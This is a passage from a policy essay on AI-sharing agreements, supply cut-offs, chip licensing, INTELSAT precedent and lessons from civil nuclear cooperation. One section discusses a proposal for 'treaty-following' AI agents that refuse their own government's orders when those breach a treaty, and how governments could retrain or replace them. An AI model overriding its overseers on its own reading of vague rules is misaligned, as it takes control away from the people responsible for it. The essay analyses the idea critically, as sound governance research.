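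Poorer countries' governments were making similar complaints before anyone proposed these agreements. In Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, declared that states that dominate information technology should not use it to hold back other countries' development. Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, complain in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that people in the Global South depend on infrastructure they don't control. The networks say a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, and they call for global public compute.

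### Recent cut-offs

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended its access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. Ukraine depended on this support in its war, and within about a week it made a concession by accepting an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The United States agreed to end the pause the same day, 11 March.

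No government is known to have used access to an AI model in this way, but the United States has shown how fast it can withdraw access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on the market, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

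The government feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else.

Most foreign customers had to wait longer than the favoured American ones. On 26 June the government let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes these organisations as major American companies and government agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Anthropic planned to restore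 general access the next day (Moon, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Foreign customers had been without the models for nearly three weeks.

The US government doesn't seem to have wanted anything from foreign governments. Its dispute was with an American company, so nothing a recipient did could have prevented the cut-off. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working, and a foreign ministry could switch to one of them. A recipient that had built its services around a model nobody else offered would have been harmed much more.

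The legal position is unclear. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export under existing rules. Two weeks after the order, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration then reportedly finished a framework for the most advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. A government negotiating for access in late 2026 therefore could not read the rules that might end that access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

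China also restricts exports of some AI technologies. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of the algorithm behind TikTok. Similar controls could one day cover advanced AI models. If they applied only to installing a model abroad, a country would need Beijing's permission to have a Chinese company set up a closed model in a local data centre, but not to use the same model over the internet. The American order, by contrast, affected remote users. A government that fears both kinds of cut-off could keep a copy of a good open-weight model in reserve.

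In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden features for tracking it or shutting it down. American lawmakers had recently proposed location checks for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features, and China published no evidence to the contrary, but Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20. Security was probably not their only motive, since they also wanted to help China's own chipmakers. Still, the dispute suggests that recipients may reject chips because they suspect hidden controls. A provider that wants to include such controls will have to let recipients inspect the design.

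### A provider that nobody can punish

A government usually keeps its promises partly because, if it breaks them, other states can retaliate and will demand better terms next time. A cautious recipient can also proceed in reversible steps. For example, it might halt its own AI programme but not dismantle it until the provider has delivered the promised benefits.

These protections stop working if the provider becomes so powerful that nobody can hurt it. Very advanced AI might give one country enormous wealth, new weapons and even a defence against nuclear attack. That country could then stop sharing without being punished. States that foresee this may refuse an agreement that would benefit everyone if all sides kept to it. MIRI asks the related question of what recourse the other parties would have if one of them controlled AI development.

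The danger matters most to states that could reduce it by staying out. Suppose the provider has a 5% chance each year of gaining such an advantage, after which everyone else gets nothing. In the earlier example, with a yearly benefit of 10, a cost of 2 and an outside option of 3, membership would then be worth 55.2. A country with no AI programme faces the same danger outside the agreement, where its position is worth only 20.7, so it should still sign.

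For a rival with a strong programme, a small risk of a betrayal that can't be punished can remove nearly all the gain from signing. Suppose the rival's outside option is worth 6 a year, and that by continuing its own research it can keep the chance of the provider breaking away at 1%. Staying out is then worth 55.0, almost as much as membership. Without the risk, staying out would be worth 60 and membership 80.

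Such a rival will want its benefits early and in a form it can keep, which conflicts with the staged delivery that protects the provider. It may also ask for limits on the provider's research, since the surest protection against a decisive advantage is to prevent anyone from gaining one.

### Sharing the licence keys

If chips need regular licences to keep running, the provider could share control of them with other states. The flexHEG design already requires several states to sign any change to a chip's rules. Petrie and colleagues think this would make it hard for one state to use the rules for its own political goals, but they admit that a worldwide system for controlling chips could still be seriously abused.

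The voting rule matters more than the number of states that vote. A licence expires unless someone renews it. If five states hold keys and all five must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut down the recipient's chips by refusing, so the recipient depends on five states instead of one.

Suppose the provider is one of the five and always refuses to sign. Each of the other four has a 90% chance of refusing if the recipient has broken the agreement, and a 20% chance if the provider is only applying political pressure.

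| Signatures needed to renew | Chance of cut-off after a real violation | Chance of cut-off for political reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 99.6% | 18% |
| Two | 95% | 3% |
| One | 66% | 0.2% |

Requiring two signatures would protect the recipient very well, with little disadvantage to the provider. But the calculation assumes that the other four decide independently, and states often vote with their allies. If two of the four always sided with the provider, the chance of a political cut-off under the two-signature rule would rise from 3% to 36%. If one of them always sided with the recipient, the chance of a cut-off after a real violation would fall from 95% to 73%. Both sides will therefore care a lot about who holds the keys.

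The manufacturer must not be able to get around the vote. If a chip accepts any firmware its manufacturer has signed, the provider's government can order the manufacturer to send an update that shuts the chip down, much as it ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models. To prevent this, the chip would have to reject updates that lacked the other states' signatures.

Some permissions could also be permanent. Petrie and colleagues describe a way to place a provider's model on secure chips in another country, so that the country could use it privately and nobody could take that access away. The country couldn't copy or change the model, or remove its safeguards. A state that left the agreement would keep its translation and tutoring services but would gain little help with forbidden training. The provider would have to accept that the state kept useful services, and trust the chips to stay secure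 even if the government took them apart.

### Waiting for a neutral finding

An agreement could bar the provider from cutting off a recipient until an independent body had found a violation. The provider would have to present evidence, and the recipient could respond. In June 2026 the American government and Anthropic disagreed about what the supposed flaw in Fable's safeguards allowed users to do, and independent experts could have tested the two accounts.

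A guilty recipient can keep using its chips while a hearing is under way. If 10,000 H100 chips ran at half speed during a 30-day hearing, they could perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly 13 times the training limit in the MIRI draft, but only about an eighth of the looser limit of 10²⁶. The delay is dangerous if the agreement is meant to ban a capability, though tolerable if it is meant to protect a lead.

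A compromise would let the provider suspend large training runs immediately but require it to keep providing everything else until the body ruled. Hospitals would keep their AI services, and an innocent recipient would lose a month of training. If the suspension proved unjustified, the provider could pay compensation from a deposit like the one a recipient might have to make.

Evidence will probably cause more trouble than delay will. Proof of a secret training run may come from a spy or an intercepted message, and the provider won't want to reveal its source to a panel of foreigners. The recipient can't answer secret evidence, but some violators will go unpunished if the panel refuses to accept it.

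A provider that promises to wait for a finding before cutting off a recipient would also have to change its own law. Rozenshtein says the American government probably acted against Anthropic through a type of letter that imposes export restrictions immediately, without public consultation. If officials keep that power over treaty recipients, a treaty may not stop them from using it before a finding.

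### Guaranteed supply and second suppliers

The provider could guarantee a minimum supply for a time after any cut-off, such as enough rented compute to run essential services. A reserve is more convincing than a promise, so members could also keep spare chips or prepaid computing time in a neutral country, much as the nuclear fuel bank keeps reactor fuel for states that can't get it elsewhere.

The guarantee can make a recipient more or less tempted to leave, depending on who can claim it. In the earlier example, where the recipient kept nothing and faced a 10% yearly risk of being cut off, membership was worth 26.3 more than leaving. Suppose the provider guarantees 4 of the yearly benefit of 10 for two years. If only recipients that the provider cut off without a finding can claim this, the gap grows to 29.9, because the guarantee makes membership safer without making leaving more attractive.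 If states that leave by choice can claim it too, the gap shrinks to 22.3. The guarantee should therefore depend on how the supply ended, which is another reason to have a neutral body.

Recipients can also protect themselves by using more than one supplier. If a recipient has a 10% chance of losing each of two suppliers in any year, and the risks are independent, its chance of losing both in the same year at some point in five years is about 5%. With only one supplier, its chance of losing that supplier over the same period is about 41%. Two American companies wouldn't give this much protection, because one government can restrict both. The recipient would need suppliers in different countries and enough engineers to move its services between them.

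If the second supplier is outside the agreement, the recipient loses much less by breaking it. In the example, raising the outside option from 3 to 6 doubles the value of leaving for a state that keeps nothing, from 30 to 60. The provider would prefer a second supplier that had also signed the agreement and would stop deliveries after a neutral finding of a breach. The recipient would then be safe from either supplier acting alone but not from both acting together. For the most advanced AI, this would probably require the United States and China to join the same agreement.

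Large customers already have some protection. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that India is OpenAI's second-largest market and might use this to demand access to frontier models and the means to develop them locally. Cutting India off would hurt American companies. A small country could get similar leverage only by negotiating jointly with its neighbours.

### Spreading chips and skills

Members could split a shared cluster across their territories and let every member use all of it over the internet. If ten members each hosted 1,000 of 10,000 chips, no government could seize more than a tenth of them, and a recipient cut off from the other sites would still have the 1,000 chips in its own territory.

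A recipient that broke the agreement could use those chips too. Like the country in the first example, it could exceed the MIRI limit within weeks but would need years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Spreading the cluster across countries therefore suits a looser agreement much better. Spreading it also makes it worse for training large models, because chips in different countries exchange data more slowly than chips in one building.

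The provider could also put some of its own most advanced chips (say, a fifth) in other members' countries, where those members could switch them off if they saw the provider trying to break away. Few other safeguards would give recipients leverage over a provider close to a decisive advantage. But the provider would be risking its chips, and perhaps its model weights, in countries it might later quarrel with. The United States seems very unlikely to agree to this on a large scale.

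Training local engineers is a relatively easy way to protect recipients against being cut off. Engineers who can install, adapt and maintain AI models let a country replace a lost service in weeks, and no provider can take their knowledge back. A state that leaves the agreement also keeps that knowledge, but people who can run finished models don't necessarily know how to train a frontier one. This safeguard probably gives recipients the most protection for the least added danger, as long as they can still get a model and the chips to run it.

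### What INTELSAT's members got from joint ownership

Recipients could own part of the AI system and vote on who may use it. The satellite organisation INTELSAT worked this way from 1964, when the United States was years ahead of everyone else in communications satellites. The US government wanted to win influence in developing countries and keep its lead, while other countries wanted telephone and television links they couldn't have built alone.

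The members owned the satellites together and built their own ground stations. Each member's votes matched its share of the investment. Comsat, an American company set up under a 1962 law, began with 61% and also managed the system. The Western European members together had 30.5%. The other members could decide nothing without Comsat, though Comsat needed support from some of them on important questions.

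Ground stations were close to an ideal benefit for the provider. They were very useful to a member but nearly useless to a state that had left, which had no satellites for them to communicate with. The few countries that built rockets, which could also serve as missiles, kept control of them. The closest equivalent an AI provider can offer is a chip that works only with a licence. But the chip's owner may be able to disable that restriction, whereas modifying a ground station cannot put a satellite into orbit.

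New INTELSAT agreements took effect in 1973 and reduced American control. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and important decisions normally needed two thirds. The American share of the investment fell to about a quarter by the 1980s as other countries used the system more. INTELSAT had more than 140 members by the time it became a private company in 2001.

If an AI agreement copied these rules for cut-offs, a provider with 40% of the votes couldn't punish a recipient on its own, because it would need the support of members with almost another 27% of the votes. But members with just over a third of the votes could also protect an ally that had broken the agreement.

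Joint ownership of INTELSAT didn't help members get things it didn't own, such as rockets. France and West Germany built a communications satellite, Symphonie, but needed an American rocket to launch it. The United States agreed only on condition that the satellite remained experimental and didn't compete commercially with INTELSAT, and it was launched in December 1974. The dispute strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew five years later. Members of a joint AI project could likewise have shares and votes while one government controlled their supply of chips. If that government used its control too freely, it might permanently lose them as customers.

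The United States also needed its partners more than an AI provider would. An international phone call has to reach someone in another country, so the satellites were worth little without foreign ground stations. An AI model, however, works in the country that built it without any foreign partner. A provider that doesn't depend on recipients has less reason to give them votes or to respect a vote it has lost.

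### AI agents that follow treaties

Governments may soon use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for much of their work. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. If such an agent ran the provider's licensing system, it would refuse to let a recipient's licences lapse before a neutral body had found a violation. The paper says that early promises to share benefits may be hard to keep enforceable in AI agreements, and suggests that such agents might make commitments easier to trust.

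Unlike most safeguards, this one could restrain both sides. The recipient's agents would refuse to help it unlock its chips or prepare a forbidden training run. The safeguard would probably work best against violations that take a lot of skilled work, such as a secret research programme, and less well against a cut-off, which an official can carry out by unplugging the licence server.

A government that controls an agent's weights can retrain the agent to ignore the treaty or replace it with one that does, and outsiders may not notice. Even an honest agent would have to interpret any vague wording in the treaty. If the provider takes a data centre offline for two months of "maintenance", for example, the agent has to decide whether that is a cut-off. Treaty-following agents could restrain a provider with a decisive advantage only if the provider relied on them too heavily to replace them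 in time.

### Joint development by middle powers

Some countries might prefer to build their own advanced AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that mid-sized economies must otherwise depend on American or Chinese AI or risk falling behind economically and militarily. A supplier they depend on can restrict their access, withhold its best models or copy their data.

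Under the plan, these countries would pool their chips, researchers and data, much as European countries pooled resources to build Airbus aircraft. They would train the models at a few central sites, and members would have guaranteed access to the models. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so Abecassis and colleagues think an inspiring project could attract many of them.

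Compute is the main obstacle. A count from October 2025 put the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, China at 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 at 79,000 combined. Those 79,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month at half speed if their owners used them for nothing else, but developers also need chips for experiments and for running finished models. The plan relies on new European sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, and projects that a leading cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028. Its supporters hope that better methods will let the partnership compete without matching American spending.

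Belfield's proposal would instead bring American allies into a US-led project. That project would start with far more chips and have a better chance of reaching the frontier, but its members would remain exposed to decisions made in Washington.

If the middle powers succeeded, they would have much less to fear from a cut-off and much less to lose by leaving a safety agreement. Anyone seeking an agreement to limit frontier AI would then have to persuade them to join as developers, with more to give up than ordinary recipients. The partnership might accept limits more readily than a single government would, since its members could watch one another. Abecassis and colleagues also expect the members' different interests to make it harder for the partnership to withhold its technology from others. That would reassure its customers, but it could also delay a justified cut-off.

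Poorer countries might gain little beyond a third provider to choose from. The plan allows members to receive rights in proportion to what they contribute, and countries without money, chips or researchers have little to offer. A third provider would still improve their bargaining position, especially if it wanted their business.

The partnership would also depend on American chips at first, as its supporters acknowledge. This is still safer than relying on remote access to American models, because ordinary chips would keep running after deliveries stopped, giving the partnership a few years to find another supplier. If the United States sold only chips that needed a new licence every 90 days, the partnership would have three months at most to do so.

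## What sharing civil nuclear technology shows

Since the 1950s, governments have shared civil nuclear technology with states that promised not to build nuclear weapons. This is the longest trial so far of the kind of bargain now proposed for AI. Suppliers feared that their help would be used to build bombs, and recipients that the supplies would stop.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt failed in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. In March an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would run every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and license the safer stages to states. In June Bernard Baruch presented a modified plan to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them.

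The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether international control or nuclear disarmament should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Americans would give up their bombs only once international control was working. This would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. The Soviet proposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented a few days later, called for states to destroy their bombs first and settle the details of control afterwards. That would have ended the American monopoly before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

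The talks had failed by the end of the year. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that any one of several causes, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world, would have been enough to make them fail. A better order of steps might not have saved the plan. But an AI agreement could stall in the same way if the leading state wanted inspectors in place abroad before it shared anything, and its rival wanted the benefits before it let inspectors in.

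### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb too. President Eisenhower then proposed a looser bargain, which became known as Atoms for Peace. Each state would keep control of its own nuclear work. Supplier states would provide reactors, fuel and training, and recipients would promise to use them peacefully. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, would check that recipients kept this promise.

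American officials also wanted influence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) quotes a 1957 report to the National Security Council, which argued that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept inspections.

The NPT turned these arrangements into a general rule in 1968. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but had to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

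That right is hard to limit because two civil processes also produce bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, from 0.7% to 3–5% for most power reactors, or to about 90% for weapons. Enriching to 4% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. Reprocessing used reactor fuel extracts plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb. The treaty doesn't mention either process, and governments still argue over whether members have a right to both.

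Technology was only one reason states complied with the treaty, though Stafford and Trager read it as a trade of knowledge for restraint. H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum of historians, questions the familiar story of a bargain and stresses that the two superpowers worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Many members also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. An AI agreement that offered only technology would reproduce only one of the reasons states complied with the nuclear treaty.

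### How India used a Canadian reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to help India build a research reactor as foreign aid. The reactor, later named CIRUS, started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Mumbai. It ran on natural uranium, so India didn't need to enrich the fuel, and it could produce about 9 kg of plutonium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain its chain reaction.

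India promised both suppliers that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement provided for inspections, and the IAEA did not exist yet. India also made fuel for the reactor from its own uranium and kept the used fuel. Between 1958 and 1964 it built a reprocessing plant with American training and equipment bought in the United States and Europe, according to Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008).

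On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise. The idea of a peaceful explosion was more plausible then than it sounds now. The United States and the Soviet Union had both studied using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours, and the NPT, which India never joined, has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. *India's Nuclear Test*, a reader's letter to the magazine *Worldview*, conceded that India might be right about its agreement with Canada but objected that people were not worried about the agreement's exact terms.

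In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India that Canada would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach, but India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, did not accept this interpretation. By then Canada had little to bargain with, because the reactor was running and India could make the fuel.

Canada's agreement with India lacked independent inspection of the reactor and its used fuel. Inspectors who tracked the plutonium could have warned Canada years before the test. The agreement also needed an explicit ban on nuclear explosives, since India could otherwise have shown inspectors the plutonium and called its plans peaceful. Neither measure would have removed the plutonium from India. Canada would have needed a right to take back the used fuel, and an Indian government willing to hand it over.

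Canada suspended its nuclear help to India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976, but the CIRUS reactor Canada had supplied ran until 2010. Supplier countries reacted to the test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for exports. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992.

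Even these penalties didn't last. In 2005 the United States agreed to resume nuclear trade with India, which had kept its weapons and was still outside the NPT. Fuhrmann recounts that Washington wanted India as a counterweight to China. A state considering a breach of an AI agreement might expect its suppliers to resume sharing once they needed its help with something else.

### Whether civil help leads to weapons programmes

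India is one case, and researchers disagree about how typical it is. Fuhrmann used a list of more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements. For each country and year from 1950 to 2000, he counted the agreements that had entitled the country to nuclear materials, technology or knowledge. He then estimated how this total affected the country's chance of starting a weapons programme, allowing for differences such as wealth, industry, alliances and military disputes.

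In Fuhrmann's main estimate, each extra agreement raises the chance of starting a programme in a given year by 11%, and the chance of acquiring a bomb by 12%. A long-standing rivalry with another state raises the chance of starting a programme by 868%, and an industrial base above a certain level raises it by 325%. A later article, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), reports that the effect is stronger for countries that face security threats. He also concludes that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, adds to the risk.

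Because the effects multiply, Argentina's increase from 15 agreements in 1968 to 23 in 1978, when it started its weapons programme, would more than double its yearly risk. But Luxembourg had 63 agreements by 2000, compared with India's 39, and the same arithmetic would make it over 700 times as likely to start a weapons programme as an otherwise identical country with none. Luxembourg probably has so many because agreements with the European atomic energy community count for each member. The number of agreements is therefore a poor measure of how much useful technology a country received. The 11% estimate also depends on the statistical adjustments; without them, it is below 2%.

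*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a reply to Fuhrmann by four researchers. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had already studied sensitive assistance, a much narrower kind of help. He counts assistance as sensitive if it includes weapons design, large amounts of bomb material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants.

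*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) finds that states that receive sensitive nuclear assistance are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Nine countries acquired them between 1945 and 2000, and three of those countries (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received such assistance. In 1958 Israel had only a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. The Soviet Union and China both refused Egypt's requests for similar help, and Egypt never acquired a bomb.

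When Fuhrmann added Kroenig's measure to his own models, sensitive help made a country roughly six to eight times as likely to acquire a bomb in a given year, but civil agreements still had their own effect. India's case supports this finding, because a research reactor like CIRUS falls outside Kroenig's definition of sensitive help.

Miller asked instead whether building nuclear power stations leads to weapons programmes. He left out research reactors, including CIRUS. The table gives his raw figures for 1954 to 2000. A country-year is one country in one year, and the last column is the product of the first two.

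| Situation | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years | Programmes started (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 | 11 |
| One operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 | 4 |

Counting reactors under construction changes the result, which depends on a handful of countries. After adjusting for wealth and industry, Miller estimates that a country with a reactor operating or under construction has 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The effect is negative in seven of his nine models. With so few cases, a modest increase in risk could easily go undetected.

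The order of events is more persuasive. Of the countries that sought weapons after 1954, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had already begun a power programme, and only Argentina had a power reactor running by then. Another 28 countries built or inherited power reactors and never seriously pursued a bomb. Of the states that sought weapons, four of the nine with power programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without.

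Miller thinks nuclear power programmes make it technically easier but politically harder to build a bomb. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated a country's weapons programme 15% of the time if it had a power reactor operating or under construction, and 52% of the time if it did not. Countries with reactors also faced American sanctions in 29% of the years in which they sought weapons, compared with 9% for countries without them. But the intelligence on countries with reactors was not clearly more accurate, because analysts overestimated their programmes much more often.

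### How the choice of recipients distorts the results

Fuhrmann finds in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) and his thesis that suppliers of civil nuclear technology favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. He also finds that countries already seeking weapons were more likely to receive civil help. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig) likewise explains sensitive nuclear assistance mainly by the supplier's strategic position.

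Suppose that ten of 100 countries secretly want a bomb. Half of those ten will start a weapons programme whether or not they receive nuclear help, and the other 90 countries never will. The ten try harder to get help, so eight of them receive it, along with 32 of the other 90. On average, four of the 40 countries with help start a programme, compared with one of the 60 without. Help therefore appears to raise the risk sixfold, even though it has no effect in this example.

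Careful suppliers would create the opposite error. If they recognised and refused nine of the ten countries that wanted a bomb, almost every weapons programme would begin in a country that had received no help, and sharing would look safer than it was. Both happened historically, so the direction of the overall bias is unknown. Fuhrmann and Miller both adjust for visible differences between countries, but they may miss a government's wish for a bomb, which it has good reason to hide.

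The same problem affects studies of the NPT, because states with no interest in nuclear weapons lose little by joining. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve it by comparing members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. They put the yearly chance of pursuing a bomb at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. CSIS considers this the best estimate available, and notes that a hidden difference between the groups would have to be quite large to reverse it. The estimate covers membership as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the promise from that of the inspections or the shared technology.

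The strongest evidence is that the risk depends on the type of help. Enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapon designs bring a state much closer to a bomb, while ordinary power reactors seem to add little risk if they are inspected. The risk from research reactors and scientific training is still disputed.

### Sealed centrifuges

A supplier can let a country enrich uranium without teaching it how to build the machines. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed, which pushes the heavier atoms outwards and leaves the lighter uranium-235 nearer the centre. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant links thousands of them. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

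Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, has since used "black box" terms for centrifuges installed abroad. The supplier builds the machines in its own factories, and its staff install and service them. The host sees the uranium going in and coming out but may not open the machines. Plants in New Mexico and southern France have worked this way since about 2010. Russia has supplied centrifuges to China on similar terms.

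The hosts accepted because centrifuges use far less electricity than the older enrichment method. The United States, France and China already had nuclear weapons, so none had much reason to seize the plant to make a bomb. The arrangement has protected trade secrets in friendly or at least cautious countries, but it hasn't been tested against a government that wants its first bomb.

In the mid-2000s, the physicist Geoffrey Forden and the former British diplomat John Thomson proposed an enrichment plant in Iran with international owners and sealed centrifuges. It would have provided that test, but it was never built. Iran already had its own centrifuges and wanted to master the technology, and the United States at the time opposed any enrichment on Iranian soil.

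Sealing the centrifuges would keep a government that seized the plant from copying them, but the government could still run low-enriched uranium through them again until it was enriched enough for a bomb, so the supplier would also need a way to disable them. Sealing AI chips would help little, since opening a chip doesn't show a country how to build the factory that made it. The supplier instead needs a technical way to restrict how the chips are used. Model weights are more like a centrifuge design, because anyone who steals them once can make as many copies as they like.

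Another proposal would change who controls the site by having an international association lease the land under enrichment and reprocessing plants. Len Weiss objected that states would lose sovereignty. *A Fuel Cycle Association Would Encourage and Reward Strong NPT Compliance*, a letter from the plan's designers, replies that the lease would be an ordinary international contract. A host government might still see the lease as foreign control of one of its most important industries, which was also the objection to foreign guards at an AI data centre.

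### Guaranteed fuel and the return of spent fuel

Most countries with nuclear power buy their fuel. When Miller wrote in 2017, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that buys its fuel gets electricity without an enrichment plant, and the supplier gains leverage over it.

Taiwan's dependence on American nuclear fuel gave the United States strong leverage. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands about its nuclear programme, because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. But both also depended on American military protection, so the fuel was only part of the pressure, as Miller acknowledges.

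Price helped steer Sweden away from reactors suited to making bomb material. Swedish planners had intended to produce electricity and bomb material in the same reactors, but by 1963 they had concluded that reactors using enriched American uranium made better financial sense. Those reactors came with American inspections and produced plutonium less suited to weapons. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low partly to encourage such choices. A cheap, reliable AI service might similarly discourage a country from building its own system, if the savings outweighed its wish for independence.

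The supplier can also take back the used fuel, along with the plutonium in it. Russia agreed to do this for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr. Used fuel has to cool for years before anyone can ship it, so the host always keeps some. Recipients often like this because it rids them of nuclear waste, but few suppliers want to import the waste.

Iran accepted Russian fuel but still insisted on enriching uranium itself. In 2005 and 2006 Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint plant on Russian territory, but Iran would not give up enrichment at home. Iran often cited its experience with Eurodif, a French-based enrichment company. It had bought a share in the company in the 1970s, but after the 1979 revolution it never received the enriched uranium it had expected. Iran may also have wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, but the Eurodif grievance made its case more persuasive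 to other developing countries.

Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, describes agreements in which the United Arab Emirates and then Taiwan promised the United States not to make nuclear fuel. The Emirates gained quick access to foreign reactors and could seek new terms if the United States gave a neighbour a better deal. Jordan and Saudi Arabia resisted the same promise because they did not want to give up a right that other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept.

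The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to reassure countries that buy their fuel. The investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million in 2006 on condition that governments added $100 million. The bank opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. A member state can buy from it at market prices if its normal supply fails for exceptional reasons and the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about the state's compliance. The buyer doesn't have to give up enrichment.

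That last condition was needed to get the bank approved. In 2009 developing countries on the IAEA's board held up plans for fuel reserves because they feared losing their right to make their own fuel. The board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, but six countries abstained, including Argentina, South Africa and Brazil, which had its own enrichment plant to protect.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. This could supply a country with one or two reactors during a dispute, but not one with twenty. No country is known to have used the bank, possibly because the ordinary market works well, so the lack of use is little evidence of whether the bank has led any country to forgo enrichment.

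### Which lessons carry over to AI

The most useful nuclear precedent is to share the service but withhold the step that leads to a weapon. A state with a power reactor can't make a usable bomb without a separate enrichment or reprocessing plant, which suppliers can refuse to sell and inspectors can look for. AI chips have no equivalent step to withhold. The chips that run a hospital's AI service can also train a forbidden model, unless the provider builds in limits on how many of them can work together or what they can run.

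States that rent computing power or use AI remotely depend on continued supply, as states that import reactor fuel do. Most power reactors need new fuel every one to two years, so a fuel cut-off leaves time to negotiate. An AI provider can end access in minutes, which makes the threat stronger but also gives recipients more reason to avoid depending on the provider. Chips could be supplied with expiring licences, which would need renewing much as a reactor needs refuelling. A copy of the model's weights needs no renewal, so supplying one is more like supplying an enrichment plant with a lifetime's supply of uranium.

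A reactor takes years to build and is hard to hide, and inspectors can count its fuel rods. A large data centre is also hard to hide, and Miller's intelligence figures suggest that regular dealings with a supplier could help reveal a secret programme. But Miller also cites research by Scott Kemp, who found that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. As training methods improve, a secret AI project could become just as hard to find.

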